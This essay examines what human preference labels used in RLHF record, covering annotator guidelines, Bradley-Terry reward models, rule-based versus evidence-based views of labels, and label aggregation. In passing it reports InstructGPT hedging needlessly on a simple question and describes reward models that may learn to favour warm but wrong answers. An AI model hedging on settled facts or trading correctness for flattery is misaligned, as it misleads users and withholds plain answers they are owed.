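# What a human preference label shows, and what it cannot show about truth

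## What a preference label contains and how it is used

A preference label records which of two or more responses to a prompt a judge chose. Companies that build language models use these labels to train models, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and to rank finished models. Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers and vote, reached about $100 million in annual revenue within roughly eight months of offering such comparisons to companies, according to Nathan Lambert in *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course.

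The meaning of a preference label is less settled than its uses. The judge may have applied a rule that somebody else wrote, or noticed a quality that any careful reader would notice. Or perhaps the label shows only that certain people favoured certain words. The difference matters most for questions of truth, because people can favour a response that is wrong.

Suppose a user asks which planet in the solar system is the hottest. One response is just "Venus." The other thanks the user for a lovely question, explains that Mercury is hottest because it orbits closest to the Sun, and offers to go through the remaining planets. The second response is warmer and more detailed, but it is wrong, because Venus has a thick atmosphere that traps heat and makes it hotter than Mercury. Now suppose a user wants a note to a colleague whose mother has died. One draft is two plain sentences of sympathy.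 The other is longer and gentler, and ends with an offer to take over some work. No fact that someone could look up would settle which draft is better. Lambert's *The Nature of Preferences* draws the same contrast between the question of who is president of the United States and a choice between two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish.

### The parts of a label

Most developers keep private both their preference data and the instructions they gave to annotators, the people who label it. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the chip company NVIDIA, is a useful exception that includes 40,476 comparisons and the annotators' guidelines.

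Each comparison started with a prompt, usually one that a real user had typed to a chatbot. The guidelines required annotators to skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice and for unsafe content, so the data contain no judgments on those subjects. Two different models from a pool of 17 each supplied a response. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part, with three to five judging each pair. They needed a relevant degree to judge science questions and work experience to judge code, and they could use a search engine but not a chatbot. Each annotator picked one of seven options and wrote a reason of 10 to 50 words. Six of the options ran from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with no option for a tie, and the seventh was "Neither response is valid".

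Preference labels depend heavily on the instructions given to annotators. Wang and colleagues told annotators to choose "much better" when one answer is entirely correct and the other contains a major mistake, so the Venus answer wins in the planet case, however charming the Mercury answer is. When two responses seemed tied, annotators were to slightly prefer the shorter one. An annotator who finds the two condolence notes equally good therefore picks the two plain sentences, and the record looks the same as if the annotator had been moved by them.

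Other projects asked their annotators a different question. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants picked the answer they would prefer to receive. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators saw the reference answer and were told to put correctness first, considering length, fluency and politeness only to break ties. An annotator could honestly choose the Mercury answer under the first instruction but would have to reject it under the second. In the data for *Constitutional AI* (2022), an early project on training harmless assistants, crowdworkers chose the more helpful response in one task and the more harmless response in another. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that even the single word "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another,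 and actionable to a third. Those three annotators could easily choose different condolence notes without disagreeing about how informative, supportive or actionable each note was.

The way responses are displayed can also affect which one an annotator prefers. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) hid which model had written each response, randomized the sides for every pair, and showed the text with its raw formatting symbols, which annotators were supposed to ignore. Some interfaces allow ties, while others require annotators to choose one response. It is hard to say in general how much such choices change the outcome, but there is some experimental evidence. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) had people compare short routes of a vehicle that gains and loses points as it moves. Changing only the question,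 with the points kept fixed, shifted the preferences people expressed, though significantly only in some settings. Training people beforehand had a stronger effect, at least within the same task. The size of these effects may not carry over to chatbot answers, because people were comparing sequences of moves in a game-like world.

Workplace habits may also affect labels. In the NVIDIA data, annotators from one contractor tended to strongly prefer one response, while those from another, who handled the prompts in languages other than English, tended to give ratings near the middle of the scale. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first contractor trained its annotators to give stronger ratings, but they acknowledge that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so the responses differed less.

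### From labels to a trained model

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes RLHF in four steps. First, annotators compare responses. Second, if several people judged the same responses, the developers combine their verdicts. Third, the developers train a reward model, a program that can score any response. Fourth, they use the scores to adjust the language model.

Combining annotators' verdicts into one label discards a lot of information. Wang and colleagues threw out every pair that even one annotator had marked "neither valid". For each remaining pair, they kept the three verdicts closest to one another. They dropped the pair if those three were still far apart and otherwise averaged them. If four annotators rate the Venus answer "much better" and a fifth prefers the Mercury answer, the combined label is "much better" for Venus and does not reflect the fifth annotator's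 disagreement. Wang and colleagues kept pairs that averaged to a tie in the published data but didn't use them to train the reward model.

The reward model usually rests on a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability of choice. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of responses A and B. Then

$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

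With scores of 1.2 and 0.4 the difference is 0.8, and the formula gives A a 69% chance. Equal scores give 50%.

Training fits the scores to the labels. For each label, the training program calculates the probability that the current scores give to the annotator's choice, and takes the negative logarithm of that probability as a penalty. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the penalty is 0.37 if the annotator chose A and 1.17 if the annotator chose B. The program repeatedly adjusts the reward model's internal settings to lower the average penalty. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, calls the formula for this probability "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly says that the formula is useful because it yields a simple penalty, but that real labels also depend on fatigue, ambiguity, expertise and disagreement about values.

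The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both gives 11.2 and 10.4 but leaves the probability at 69%. A score of 11.2 therefore does not show that a response is excellent, or even acceptable. Because annotators compare responses to the same prompt, the labels also do not determine how a score on the planet question compares with a score on a condolence note. The scores would fit the labels equally well if 10 were added to every planet answer's score and the notes' scores stayed the same.

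The 69% could come from a hundred people of whom 69 firmly want A and 31 firmly want B, or from a hundred people who all waver and would each pick A about seven times in ten.

In the last step the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. In Lambert's notation the algorithm maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

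where the first term is the average score of the model's responses y to prompts x. The second is a penalty for drifting away from the model as it stood before this stage, and β sets how heavily the drift counts. Adding 10 to every score raises the first term by 10 whatever the model does, so here too the constant makes no difference. Some newer methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model from the comparisons directly, but as Coyne observes they still depend on human preference data.

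No step in this procedure checks the temperature of Venus, so facts can affect the reward model only through whoever or whatever chooses between the answers. If annotators mostly choose the Venus answer, the model may come to favour correct answers. If they mostly choose the Mercury answer, it can fit their labels by scoring warmth and detail highly, and it will then do the same for answers to other questions. In mathematics, the choice need not be made by a person. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, describes pairs in which the "chosen" response has the correct answer and the "rejected" response has an incorrect one. The same formula can train on these pairs, although they don't record anyone's preference.

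### What the record leaves out

Most obviously, a preference label omits the reason for the choice. When annotators do write reasons, the reasons are mixed. Wang and colleagues searched their annotators' reasons for certain words and found terms linked to correctness in 49% of them, to clarity and coherence in about as many, and to length or detail in 31%. The search used a short list of common words, so the true shares are probably higher. A Bradley-Terry reward model is not given these reasons. For a single pair, its data is the same whether "Venus" won because it is right or because it is short, and the model can separate the two reasons only if other pairs set correctness against brevity.

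A bare choice shows which option a person prefers, but not how strongly. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who chooses apples over oranges and bananas over grapes. Those two choices don't reveal which preference is stronger. Strength matters when outcomes are uncertain. To choose between a safe, mediocre action and a risky one that is usually good but occasionally disastrous, a system needs information about how much people prefer the good outcome.

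Graded scales recover some of this information. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who judged the same pair in two sessions preferred the same answer both times in 73.9% of cases if they had first called it "much better", and in 58.6% if they had called it "slightly better". With only 75 repeated comparisons, the gap is suggestive at most, but it is in the expected direction, and the researchers relied on it enough to test models on the "much better" pairs alone. Developers often collect the grades and then discard them. Lambert notes that some early projects used an eight-point scale but still reduced each rating to a winner and a loser for training. Meta used the grades to train Llama 2 but dropped them for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains at scale.

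A preference label covers only the responses that were compared. A third answer to the planet question, naming Venus and kindly explaining why Mercury is cooler, would probably beat both others, but the label gives no information about it. The chosen answer is often just the better of those shown and, as Lambert puts it, "not a globally correct answer."

Both answers in a pair may be bad. If the choice had been between Mercury and Mars, one would still have won, and the reward model would have received the same kind of data as when Venus wins. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes this as learning to rank two options without learning what makes either good. A "neither" option helps the people who clean the data, but it helps the reward model less, at least in the NVIDIA project, because pairs marked "neither" were not used to train it.

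### Four statements that look like one

An annotator who clicks on A might be willing to assert any of four claims: "I prefer A", "A fits the instructions better", "A is better", and "A is true". In an easy case, all four are true. For example, an astronomer who dislikes chatty answers and is following the NVIDIA guidelines could assert all four about the Venus answer. Perhaps this is why people so readily treat them as the same claim.

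"I prefer A" is a statement about the annotator. Someone can know that Venus is the hottest planet and still like the answer that says Mercury more. A click also doesn't prove that the annotator has a preference, since an annotator who must rate two routine greetings has to click on something even if they like both equally. Lambert cites the economist Amartya Sen, who distinguished choice from preference in 1973, and Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about.

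Whether "A fits the instructions better" is true depends on the written guidelines. An annotator who finds two condolence notes equally good, and picks A because the guidelines say to choose the shorter one, can make this statement without preferring A. If the guidelines change, the statement may become false even though the notes and the annotator's feelings about them have not changed.

Unlike the other three, "A is true" makes no comparison. Both answers to a question can be true, or neither. It also does not clearly apply to a condolence note, which may be tactful or clumsy but is hardly true or false as a whole. Where it does apply, it holds if the response is correct, meaning that it agrees with a standard independent of whether the judge likes it. A click in itself shows approval, a favourable verdict that a judge can give to a correct or incorrect response.

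The last of the four, "A is better", is the hardest to classify. It mentions no annotator and no guidelines, so it sounds like "A is true", a claim someone could be mistaken about. But with the condolence notes, it is not obvious what a mistake would be. Suppose the head of a project thinks an annotator picked the wrong note. Coyne argues that developers seldom make clear what role they have given their annotators. Depending on that role, the head may simply overrule the annotator, ought to treat the label as evidence and think again, or has to accept it as the verdict of someone entitled to give one. The views disagree about the underlying question of what, if anything, would make a preference label wrong.

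## The view that a label records a choice under a rule

On one view, a preference label is wrong when the annotator has misapplied the rule. Choosing A means only that A fits the standard the annotator was given better than B does. The annotator need not like A or think it good. An annotator who breaks a tie between the condolence notes by choosing the shorter one, as the guidelines require, has labelled them correctly, even if most grieving people would rather receive the longer one.

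The view fits how most annotators work. They are paid, follow written instructions, and often have to pass a test first. Other people write the prompts and will use the model, so it would be a little odd to treat the annotators' choices as expressions of personal taste.

### Asking for a rule or for an opinion

The distinction behind this view comes from research on subjects such as hate speech, where people disagree about the right label. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) separated prescriptive annotation, in which annotators apply one written standard, from descriptive annotation, in which annotators report their own views and the project keeps the differences. A social media company that wants a program to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying how opinions about hate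 speech vary needs descriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues consider neither approach superior, but they warn against not choosing between them, because the resulting labels neither apply one standard consistently nor give a usable survey of opinion.

To illustrate the difference, they randomly split 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful.

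| Group | Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | A short prompt to use their own judgment | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | Same as the prescriptive group | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

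Kappa corrects the agreement figure for matches that would happen by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Correcting for chance makes a large difference here. If most posts get the same label, two annotators who never looked at the posts would still often agree. The published figures for the descriptive group imply chance agreement of about 67%, so the observed 73.9% is only slightly better than chance.

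The jump to 93.7% is strong evidence for the rule view. People from the same pool as those who disagreed about hatefulness mostly set their opinions aside when given a detailed standard.

The control group is just as informative. Its members answered the question about criteria and had a definition in front of them, yet they agreed no more than the people who reported their personal feelings. The two groups did not differ systematically in which posts divided them, either. Telling people that there are criteria evidently does not make them apply the same criteria. An instruction to choose the "more helpful" response looks much more like the control group's short definition than like detailed guidelines, so labels given under it probably contain a good deal of personal opinion, whatever the project intended. (That is an extrapolation, since the experiment used yes-or-no judgments about single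 posts and not comparisons of chatbot answers.)

### Standing in for the designers

In the extension model, one of three roles that Coyne describes for annotators, annotators extend the judgments of the designers who wrote the rule to cases the designers have no time to decide themselves. An annotator should try to answer as the designers would. Designers who disagree with a label have no reason to hesitate before overruling it, because its only purpose was to reproduce their own verdict.

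In this model, gold labels are the designers' own answers. The designers should choose annotators who are likely to answer as they would, test them against the gold labels, and drop those who diverge too much. They can treat disagreement among annotators as noise, and they don't need a pool that resembles the public. Coyne expects a pool that answers as the designers would to lean towards people demographically similar to the designers.

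One reason for this arrangement, which Coyne mentions, is that a company has an interest in how its own product talks to people. That interest seems strongest on matters of style, such as whether a chatbot sounds excited or neutral. The arrangement also keeps responsibility with the company, which can hardly blame its annotators for verdicts that were meant to be its own. But Coyne warns of elitism and paternalism, because an arbitrary few decide how the system behaves. That worry motivates a different model, in which annotators have authority of their own.

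InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI trained from GPT-3, is the clearest historical case of extension. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and said plainly that they had not aligned the models to "human values" in any broader sense. They hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses at a time. The researchers wrote the contractors' instructions and answered their questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Before hiring, they tested how well candidates handled sensitive prompts and how often candidates agreed with them on a labelling task. Coyne reports a soft cutoff of 75% agreement.

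The standard changed between training and evaluation. When annotators labelled training data, they put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". If a user requested a leaflet arguing, falsely, that Mercury is the hottest planet, a fluent, persuasive leaflet could win in training and lose in evaluation, even if the annotator's opinion of it stayed the same. The rule view easily explains the different labels, because the annotator applied a different rule each time.

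In other respects InstructGPT fits the extension model less well. Coyne points out that the instructions asked annotators in general terms to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which left them to guess whether to apply company policy, common opinion or their own judgment. Screening also did not obviously make annotators more uniform. The screened annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a separate group from the same vendors, who had taken no screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, though the two groups may have judged somewhat different material.

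The designers also may not have had one verdict for annotators to copy. Ouyang and colleagues cite an earlier project on summarising text in which researchers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. If two designers would choose different responses, annotators cannot follow an instruction to "answer as the designers would".

### Changing the standard

If labels record the application of a standard, changing the standard should change people's labels even when their goals stay the same. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues came close to testing this in their driving game. The scoring, and so the goal, was the same for everyone, but a person could compare two routes in either of two ways. They could count the points the vehicle collected along each route, or they could judge the driver's decisions by how far each move fell short of the best one available. The researchers explain the difference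 with the example of a lottery, where winning is better than losing but buying a ticket is still a poor decision.

The researchers taught some participants to calculate one of these quantities, gave them practice with feedback, and then had them judge 50 pairs of routes. Both kinds of training clearly moved participants' choices towards the standard they had learned. The points standard carried over to a new game with a spaceship, but the decision standard did not. The researchers suspect that participants were tired from doing the harder calculation and then having to learn a new game.

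Rewording the question had a weaker effect, which depended on the wording. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved people slightly but significantly towards counting points. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" produced no significant change. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the vehicle to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping to make people consider where the vehicle was likely to end up, but the only significant shift was towards judging the driver's decisions.

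Each of these conditions had only nine or ten people, so the exact sizes of the effects mean little, but their direction favours the rule view, particularly for training. People who had received no special training or wording already leaned towards judging decisions. They brought a standard that nobody at the project had written, so a label can follow a rule other than the project's.

### What counts as a mistake

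In prescriptive annotation, a disagreement between two annotators is a sign that something has gone wrong. Röttger and colleagues say that either an annotator misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are unclear or incomplete and need rewriting. Under the extension model, a label can also be wrong when the annotator follows the wording of the guidelines faithfully, if the designers would have chosen differently in that case.

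On this view, facts matter to a label only if the rule makes them matter. Under the NVIDIA guidelines they do, so an annotator who sincerely believes that Mercury is the hottest planet, and picks that answer, has misapplied the rule while trying to follow it. Coyne allows that designers may want annotators to track some independent standard, and says they should then hire people for their knowledge of the subject, not for their resemblance to the designers. But if the rule were to choose the friendlier answer, and that answer named Mercury, an annotator who chose the true answer, Venus, would have misapplied the rule.

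High agreement therefore shows that annotators conform to a standard, not that the responses they choose are good. Suppose a project told its annotators to treat the planet nearest the Sun as the hottest. Careful annotators would almost always pick the Mercury answer, and agreement would be high, even though Venus is hotter. The 93.7% agreement in the hate speech experiment has the same limitation, because guidelines that drew the line elsewhere might have produced just as much agreement on different labels.

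OpenAI instructed InstructGPT's annotators to reward epistemic humility, meaning a willingness to admit uncertainty, and the finished model sometimes hedged on simple questions. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it listed unpredictable factors such as the ball's size and speed, although the pumpkin would very likely explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their instruction partly caused the hedging. If so, the annotators who rewarded hedging were correctly applying a flawed standard.

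Matching labels do not prove that annotators applied the same rule. In *Let Guidelines Guide You*, Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024) had two annotators read 200 sentences from news articles and pick which of 12 guidelines applied to each. The annotators did not know which guidelines indicated "subjective" and which "objective"; the researchers worked out the labels afterwards. The two annotators picked different guidelines in 115 cases, but in 66 of those the resulting label was the same. A second pair, who labelled the sentences in the ordinary way, reported that they relied more on their own criteria as the work went on and consulted the guidelines mainly for difficult sentences.

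Four annotators are too few to show how common this is, and with only two labels available, some matches were bound to occur by chance. But most preference labels also record a choice between two options, and a project that records only the choice would count all 66 cases as successes. The alternative, having annotators pick guidelines, took about 150 minutes per hundred sentences, compared with 60 minutes for ordinary labelling.

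### Whether principles settle the choice

All of this assumes that a rule picks out one response. Often annotators have only broad principles, such as being helpful and avoiding harm, and these may not determine an answer. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how often such principles do determine one.

They took 21 principles and asked, for each pair of responses, which response each principle favoured on its own, if either. They classed a pair as consensus if at least one principle favoured a response and none favoured the other. A pair was a conflict if two principles favoured different responses, as when "take an aspirin" is more helpful but "see a doctor" does more to refer the user to an expert. It was a case of indifference if no principle favoured either response. The principles determine the choice only when there is consensus.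 In a conflict the annotator has to decide which principle should take priority, and under indifference the principles offer no guidance.

Buyl and colleagues applied this scheme to 2,354 comparisons from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset and 16,422 from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset from a group at Peking University. Principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs. The other 80–85% showed either consensus, which supports the rule view, or indifference, which counts against it, so the low rate of conflict alone is weak support for that view. Each of the 21 principles, taken alone, was indifferent in more than half of the pairs.

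In one conflict from HH-RLHF, a user with no work experience wants to invent some to get a job as a lawyer. One response offers to help fix the résumé. The other asks whether the résumé is bad because the user has not done the things it claims. Being helpful and being non-threatening favoured the offer, while avoiding professional advice and prioritising the common good favoured the question. The annotator chose the question, but someone else could have used the same list of principles to support the offer.

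When the principles agreed on the better response, human annotators chose the other one in 28.9% of cases in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call this "arbitrariness". Random choices would have gone against the consensus half the time, so the principles predict human choices, though far from perfectly.

Some principles also tended to win these conflicts, though none won every time. Buyl and colleagues gave each principle a weight and used the Bradley-Terry formula, with principles in place of responses, to predict which principle would win. In the HH-RLHF data, rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty ranked near the top, and helpfulness and obedience near the bottom, as one might expect in data on harmlessness.

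On the rule view, the 28.9% figure is not an error rate, because the annotators had never received these 21 principles and so could not have broken them. The principles came from a separate project, *Collective Constitutional AI*, whereas Anthropic had mostly let its crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. The PKU dataset has 19 specific categories of harm, and its annotators departed from the consensus about half as often. That difference fits the rule view, but the datasets differ in too many ways for the comparison to be conclusive.

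The other serious limitation is that the study used GPT-4o to judge which response each principle favoured. When GPT-4o was also used as an annotator, its choices went against the consensus in less than 1% of cases, which Buyl and colleagues attribute to its consistency with its own judgements. The choices of two other models, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, went against the consensus in 15.6% and 9.3% of the HH-RLHF cases. Some of the human departures from the consensus may therefore come from people who interpreted a principle differently from GPT-4o, and perhaps more sensibly. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that even deciding whether a response rejects cruelty can require discretion.

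The scheme also affects the counts. One principle is enough for a "consensus" if the other 20 are indifferent, so a response can win by consensus only because it sounds less like professional advice. The list also includes one principle that puts the common good above individual rights and another that puts individual liberty above collective welfare, which makes some conflict inevitable. A company writing principles for its own annotators would presumably avoid such a contradiction.

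So the percentages are weak evidence of how well annotators follow rules. Still, broad principles leave some comparisons open, and a label does not record which ones. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that in such cases someone has to make a further judgment, perhaps in writing the instructions or tie-breaking rules or in deciding how to combine verdicts, and that nobody can recover this judgment from the labels alone. But Razeghi goes too far in describing choices against a consensus as misreading or ignoring the text of the principles, because these annotators had no such text.

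### Judges and pupils

Legal philosophers have argued for decades about what a judge does when the rules give no clear answer. H. L. A. Hart's example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but its wording does not settle whether it covers roller skates. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart argued that general words have a core of settled meaning and an uncertain edge, and that a judge who decides a case at the edge must make a choice that the law does not dictate.

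If Hart is right, the rule view holds for some labels and fails for others. The NVIDIA guidelines settle the choice between a correct answer and a badly mistaken one, but they less clearly cover the choice between two condolence notes. The tie-breaking rule favours the shorter note only after the annotator has judged that the notes are tied, and it doesn't determine whether they are.

Ronald Dworkin, Hart's best-known critic, thought that this gave judges too much freedom. He pointed to *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 New York case about a young man who had murdered his grandfather to inherit under his will. The statute on wills seemed to give him the property, but the court refused to let him have it, on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. For Dworkin, a rule either applies or does not, while a principle must be weighed against other principles. He thought a judge in a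 hard case still has a duty to find the decision that the law as a whole best supports, and can fail to find it, even if competent lawyers disagree about what it is.

Dworkin's account would extend the rule view to hard comparisons. An annotator who weighs helpfulness against caution would still be trying to find the choice best supported by the guidelines, their examples and their evident purpose. But a supervisor could no longer simply look up the standard, and the account assumes a reasonably coherent body of decisions to interpret. Courts build one by publishing reasons, following precedents and hearing appeals. Annotators usually record only their choice, and Buyl and colleagues note that training can reproduce the effects of such choices across millions of conversations without comparable review. Hart's description therefore seems to fit most annotation, as companies now practise it,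 better than Dworkin's.

Even rules that look perfectly clear raise a further puzzle. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who has learned to add 2 and does so correctly up to 1000, then continues with 1004, 1008 and 1012, thinking this is going on in the same way. The earlier answers fit the rule the teacher had in mind, but they also fit "add 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that". The teacher can explain further, but the pupil can misunderstand the explanation too. Saul Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), turned this into a general challenge by asking what makes it true that someone has been following one rule all along, and not a strange alternative that gives the same results in every case so far. He argued that neither the person's past answers nor anything in their mind could determine which rule it was.

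A milder version of this problem affects every screening test. Suppose a candidate matches the researchers' gold labels on every tied pair by choosing the shorter response. The candidate may be following the rule "prefer the shorter response" or the rule "prefer the shorter response, except in condolence notes". If the test contains no condolence notes, nobody can tell which rule it is until later. A longer test rules out more of the alternative rules, but never all of them.

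Kripke's own claim is much stronger, but it casts doubt on arithmetic as much as on annotation, so it gives no special reason to distrust labels. His proposed solution is more relevant. He suggests that people count someone as adding when that person's answers agree with the community's, and that there is no deeper fact to appeal to. On this account, agreement among annotators is part of grasping the rule as well as evidence that they have grasped it. Worked examples and a shared chat room might then help determine the rule as much as the written guidelines do. Many philosophers reject both Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein and his solution, and even if he is right, the rule that annotators share may be a bad one.

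### Refining the rule by precedent

A defender of the rule view can accept much of this and reply that rules improve with use. When annotators disagree about a case, the designers can decide it and add the decision to the guidelines as a precedent. Röttger and colleagues describe repeated rounds of this, and mention that Facebook's guidelines for moderators had reached 300 pages by 2021. InstructGPT's chat room served a similar purpose. Discussion also helped in the guideline-picking study, where Ruggeri and colleagues report that the two annotators resolved 72 of their 115 disagreements by adopting one annotator's choice, and 25 by agreeing on something neither had picked.

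This is a good reply to anyone who demands that rules settle every conceivable comparison. The view requires only that guidelines settle most of the comparisons annotators actually see, and the hate speech experiment shows that guidelines can do this for at least one contested subject.

But refinement has limits. Buyl and colleagues describe a trade-off. Adding principles reduces indifference but is likely to create new conflicts, while making principles more specific reduces conflict but may leave more cases that no principle covers. Precedents also need interpreting. If the designers have ruled that a note to a colleague whose mother has died should offer practical help, someone still has to decide whether the ruling covers a colleague whose dog has died. Each change to the guidelines also leaves labels that annotators gave under the old version. Unless the project pays to label those cases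 again, which Ruggeri and colleagues warn is costly, its data will use one name for labels given under different rules.

Some published standards leave some choices to judgment. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, combines firm rules with broader principles and with defaults that users and developers can change. Although it sets standards for models rather than annotators, anyone who used it to compare two responses could settle some choices with a firm rule but would have to judge what the principles require in others.

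## The view that a label is evidence of a quality anyone could recognise

Annotators often choose the same response even when no rule tells them which to choose. The InstructGPT contractors who had taken no screening test agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, although their instructions described good responses only in general terms. One explanation is that people are noticing something about the responses themselves. On this view, a preference label is like a doctor's reading of an X-ray. The reading can be mistaken, and asking several doctors is safer than asking one, but whether a reading is correct depends on the bone, not on the doctor's instructions.

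The planet question fits this description easily. The condolence notes are harder to fit, but people do correct their judgments of such things. An annotator might prefer the longer note and then notice that its offer to take over some work could sound like a complaint that the colleague is falling behind. Most people in that position would say they had missed something, not that their taste had changed. The view also explains why projects pay several people to judge the same pair, although a pollster measuring opinion would also ask several people.

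### How much a label could show

Someone could cite an annotator's choice of response A to support four increasingly strong claims: this annotator finds A better, this pool of annotators does, all competent judges would, and anyone would.

Even a claim about one annotator's preference needs more than one label. Researchers would have to ask the annotator again on another day, with the two responses swapped on the screen, and check whether the choice stays the same. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports that people who had called a response "slightly better" chose it again only 58.6% of the time.

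Supporting a claim about the pool requires a random sample of it, and three to five people are a small sample. If 60% of a large pool prefers A, a majority of five randomly chosen members will prefer A only 68% of the time. A larger sample is more reliable, but it still describes only the pool, which may be one contractor's staff.

To show that all competent judges would prefer A, a project needs a test of competence that doesn't depend on whether the judge picks A. For the planet question, the test could be knowledge of astronomy. For condolence notes, it might be experience of grief or practice in writing to grieving people. David Hume proposed a general list of what makes a good critic. The project would then need judges who pass the test, come from different backgrounds and reach the same verdict independently. If it drops everyone who disagrees with its gold labels and then reports that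 its competent annotators agree, it has assumed what it set out to show.

The claim that anyone would find A better is plausible if "anyone" means anyone who understood both responses, knew the relevant facts and paid attention. Taken literally, it is almost always false, since some people sincerely believe that Mercury is the hottest planet. Supporting the narrower claim requires agreement across languages, ages and cultures, and an explanation of what each remaining dissenter missed. NVIDIA's annotators came from 77 countries and regions, but at most five people judged each pair, so their labels can't show whether people from all those places would make the same choice. Even universal agreement would only be evidence of correctness, because facts such as Venus being hotter than Mercury were true before anybody knew them.

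### Evidence of facts and evidence of opinion

Coyne calls this role for annotators the evidence model. Designers who disagree with a label have to take it as a reason to think they may be wrong, much as someone who is sure a shop is open should think again when a neighbour says it's shut. They can't simply overrule the label, as they can when annotators stand in for them.

A label may be evidence about a fact, such as whether a chatbot stated the right dose of a medicine, or about what a community believes or values, such as whether people would find a phrase offensive. In Coyne's account, almost every practical decision depends on which of these the project wants. To check doses, it should hire people who know medicine and ask them what they think is true. To learn about offence, it should recruit a representative sample, or people who are unusually good at judging what others think, and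 it can ask whether most people would be offended. Although agreement among annotators is reassuring when they are checking a dose, their disagreement about offence may accurately reflect a divided community. If 30% of them are offended, the project needs to record that share, which a majority vote would hide.

Suppose 60% of a community wrongly believes that Mercury is the hottest planet. A majority label for Mercury is then good evidence of what the community believes, but misleading evidence about which planet is hottest.

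Coyne's main historical example is Anthropic's 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant, which produced the HH-RLHF data. Anthropic chose crowdworkers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, not for agreeing with its researchers, and banned only a few whose work was very poor. It hoped that varied data and "the 'wisdom of the crowd'" would give as good a return as a smaller dataset that it had checked more thoroughly. That phrase could mean the crowd was wise about how helpful a response really was, or about what people in general find helpful. Coyne also points out that Anthropic discussed hard cases with the crowdworkers in a Slack channel, which mixed the researchers' judgments into the evidence they were collecting.

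Coyne argues that the evidence model doesn't fit questions on which reasonable people persistently disagree and which no factual or social standard settles. Anyone who thinks that labels on the condolence notes are evidence of a real quality therefore has to show that a standard exists for judging them.

### Estimating a hidden truth

If labels are noisy readings of a hidden truth, statisticians can estimate both the truth and each annotator's reliability without an answer key. A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published the standard method in 1979. They had in mind medical records in which several doctors may give different answers about the same patient.

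Applied to preference labels, a simple version of the method supposes that every pair has one truly better response and that annotator *j* picks it with probability *a<sub>j</sub>*. The calculation begins by treating the majority's choice in each pair as the truth. It then estimates each annotator's reliability from how often that annotator matches the current guesses, and revises the guesses by giving reliable annotators more weight. These two steps repeat until the numbers settle. If neither response has a head start, the odds that A is better are

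$$\frac{P(A \text{ better})}{P(B \text{ better})} = \prod_{j \text{ chose } A} \frac{a_j}{1-a_j} \; \times \prod_{j \text{ chose } B} \frac{1-a_j}{a_j}$$

If one annotator who is right 90% of the time chooses A, and two who are each right 60% of the time choose B, the odds that A is better are 9 × ⅔ × ⅔ = 4 to 1. A therefore has an 80% chance of being better, even though most annotators chose B. Dawid and Skene's full method also treats different kinds of error separately, since a doctor may often pass an unfit patient but seldom fail a fit one.

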